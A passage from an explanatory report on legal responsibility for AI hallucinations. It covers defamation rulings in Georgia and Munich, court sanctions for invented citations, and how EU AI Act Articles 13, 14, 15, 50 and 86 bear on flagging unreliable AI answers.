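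But Riehl had more than the disclaimers to warn him. He was familiar with the lawsuit, knew from experience that ChatGPT could invent things, and had just seen a message that it couldn't open the document. That message was a warning about the summary he then requested, and was far more informative than a general notice in the terms of use. The ruling therefore offers little guidance on readers who have none of these clues. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, considers the case too weak to teach much. He adds that if such disclaimers are enough to defeat a defamation claim, there is no point in bringing one.

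A German court was less willing to assume that users will be careful. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* reports that on 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich granted an interim injunction over a Google AI Overview that had wrongly linked a publishing house to subscription scams. German case law protects search engines that merely list other people's pages. The court held that this protection didn't apply because an overview is new text and therefore Google's own content, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI overviews are Google's own words* (2026). The court applied the ordinary German law on false factual claims about companies, according to TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*.

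Google argued that users could check the links and knew they shouldn't trust AI blindly. The court rejected both points and found that nothing had indicated to readers that the content was unreliable, as Connor reported for DW. According to *Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results*, the cited pages did not support the claims, so checking the links would have exposed the problem. The court ordered Google to stop spreading the claims and to pay 80% of the costs. Google said it would appeal.

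A visible warning might not have helped Google, despite the court's remark about the missing indication. The court told Google to stop publishing the claims, not to label them, and a false accusation can do harm even with "60% sure" beside it. The Munich and Georgia rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the Georgia court considered what one well-informed journalist would have believed, while any member of the public who searched could see the overview.

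### Invented citations in court

Courts hold people responsible for filing invented citations, whatever the AI said about the citations. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the court imposed a $5,000 penalty on the lawyers, and many similar cases have followed. Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, collects decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI had made up. It leaves out most cases in which this was only alleged. It held 1,455 cases in mid-May 2026 and 2,334 by 23 November, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

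Quarterly case counts may have peaked. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first eight weeks of the fourth. At that pace, the fourth quarter would end at about 200. He credits the decline largely to better models and tools, and he doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered. The latest figures could still rise as he finds more decisions, and the database can include only errors that someone noticed.

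Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the cases involve people representing themselves. They are often the least able to recognise a fake case. Hicks also describes subtler mistakes, such as arguments that hurt the client. A court can catch an invented case by looking it up, but it may never notice a bad argument, so a fall in invented citations doesn't show that the other errors have fallen.

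Penalties can be much harsher than the one in *Mata*. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that in a 2026 case, a judge barred a California lawyer from representing the plaintiffs in an insurance dispute and ordered payment of up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. Some courts have also written the duty to check into their rules. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a rule change that requires filings to include verification that the authorities in them "exist and are accurately cited". Checking is still necessary with specialised legal tools. UNC Law Library also cites a 2025 study, which found that tools that retrieve real legal documents still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time.

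These rules and penalties all apply to the person who files the document. They give lawyers a strong reason to check every citation, but they don't require an AI company to mark the ones that are likely to be false.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the most detailed law on what AI systems must disclose. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it has a use listed in Annex III, such as in hiring, education, law enforcement or access to essential services, or because it is part of a regulated product under Annex I. The Act distinguishes between providers, who develop a system, and deployers, who use it in their work.

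The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act to postpone its high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The table shows the five articles most relevant to warnings. Its dates come from the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* and the amended *Article 113*, which sets the Act's starting dates.

| Article | Main duty | Covers | Applies from |
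|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Give deployers instructions, including the accuracy to expect and help with interpreting the output | High-risk systems | 2 December 2027 (Annex III), 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| 14 | Design the system so that people can oversee and override it | High-risk systems | Same dates |
| 15 | Achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and declare it | High-risk systems | Same dates |
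| 50 | Disclose that a person is dealing with AI, and mark AI-made content | Chatbots and content generators, at any level of risk | 2 August 2026, with marking by some existing systems from 2 December 2026 |
| 86 | Explain the AI's role in a decision about someone | Decisions based on most Annex III systems | 2 August 2026 |

Articles 13 and 15 require the provider to state how accurate the system was overall in testing, by which measures, and which known circumstances could make it less accurate. This helps an organisation decide whether to buy the system and where to use it. But the declared accuracy is the same for every answer, so it doesn't show which answers are wrong. Information about circumstances is more useful, because it can work like the descriptions of typical failures that Blanchard and colleagues found promising.

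Article 86 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to explain certain decisions they make using a high-risk system's output, if the person affected asks. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must clearly explain the system's part in the decision and the decision's main elements. agentliability-eu's *EU AI Act Article 86* notes that this right applies even if a human made the final decision, whereas the related rule in EU data protection law covers only fully automated decisions.

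Such an explanation can expose an error, because people often know the facts of their own case. A job applicant can object, for example, after learning that a system counted two years of experience instead of twelve. But the explanation comes after the decision and only on request, and the deployer must give it whether the output was right or wrong. Article 86 already applies, but it may have little effect at first because the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027.

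Article 50 concerns where content comes from. A chatbot's provider must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* lists the article's other subjects: synthetic content, systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric data, and deepfakes or published text on matters of public interest. The required label is the same on true and false statements, but published text on matters of public interest does not need one if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. This exemption gives publishers a reason to have AI-written text checked.

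Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring systems to flag doubtful answers. The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to spot anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stay aware that they may rely on it too much. A provider could meet these requirements partly by showing calibrated confidence or highlighting doubtful outputs, but the article doesn't require either. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the article generally requires two people to confirm every match, not only doubtful ones, before anyone acts on it.

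Neither the five articles nor the court rulings and filing rules described above require a system to flag the particular answers that are likely to be wrong. Most everyday questions also fall outside the high-risk rules. Under Article 50, someone who asks a general chatbot about a refund or a legal precedent is entitled to know that the reply comes from an AI, but not how likely it is to be wrong.

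A duty to flag doubtful answers would also be hard to write. If a law penalised only unflagged wrong answers, providers could comply by flagging everything, which would be no different from the standing notice users already see. The law would also have to limit false alarms and specify the questions used to measure both false alarms and missed errors. The technical standards for high-risk systems could set such limits for narrow uses, where providers can collect answers marked right or wrong, but could hardly do so for a general assistant.
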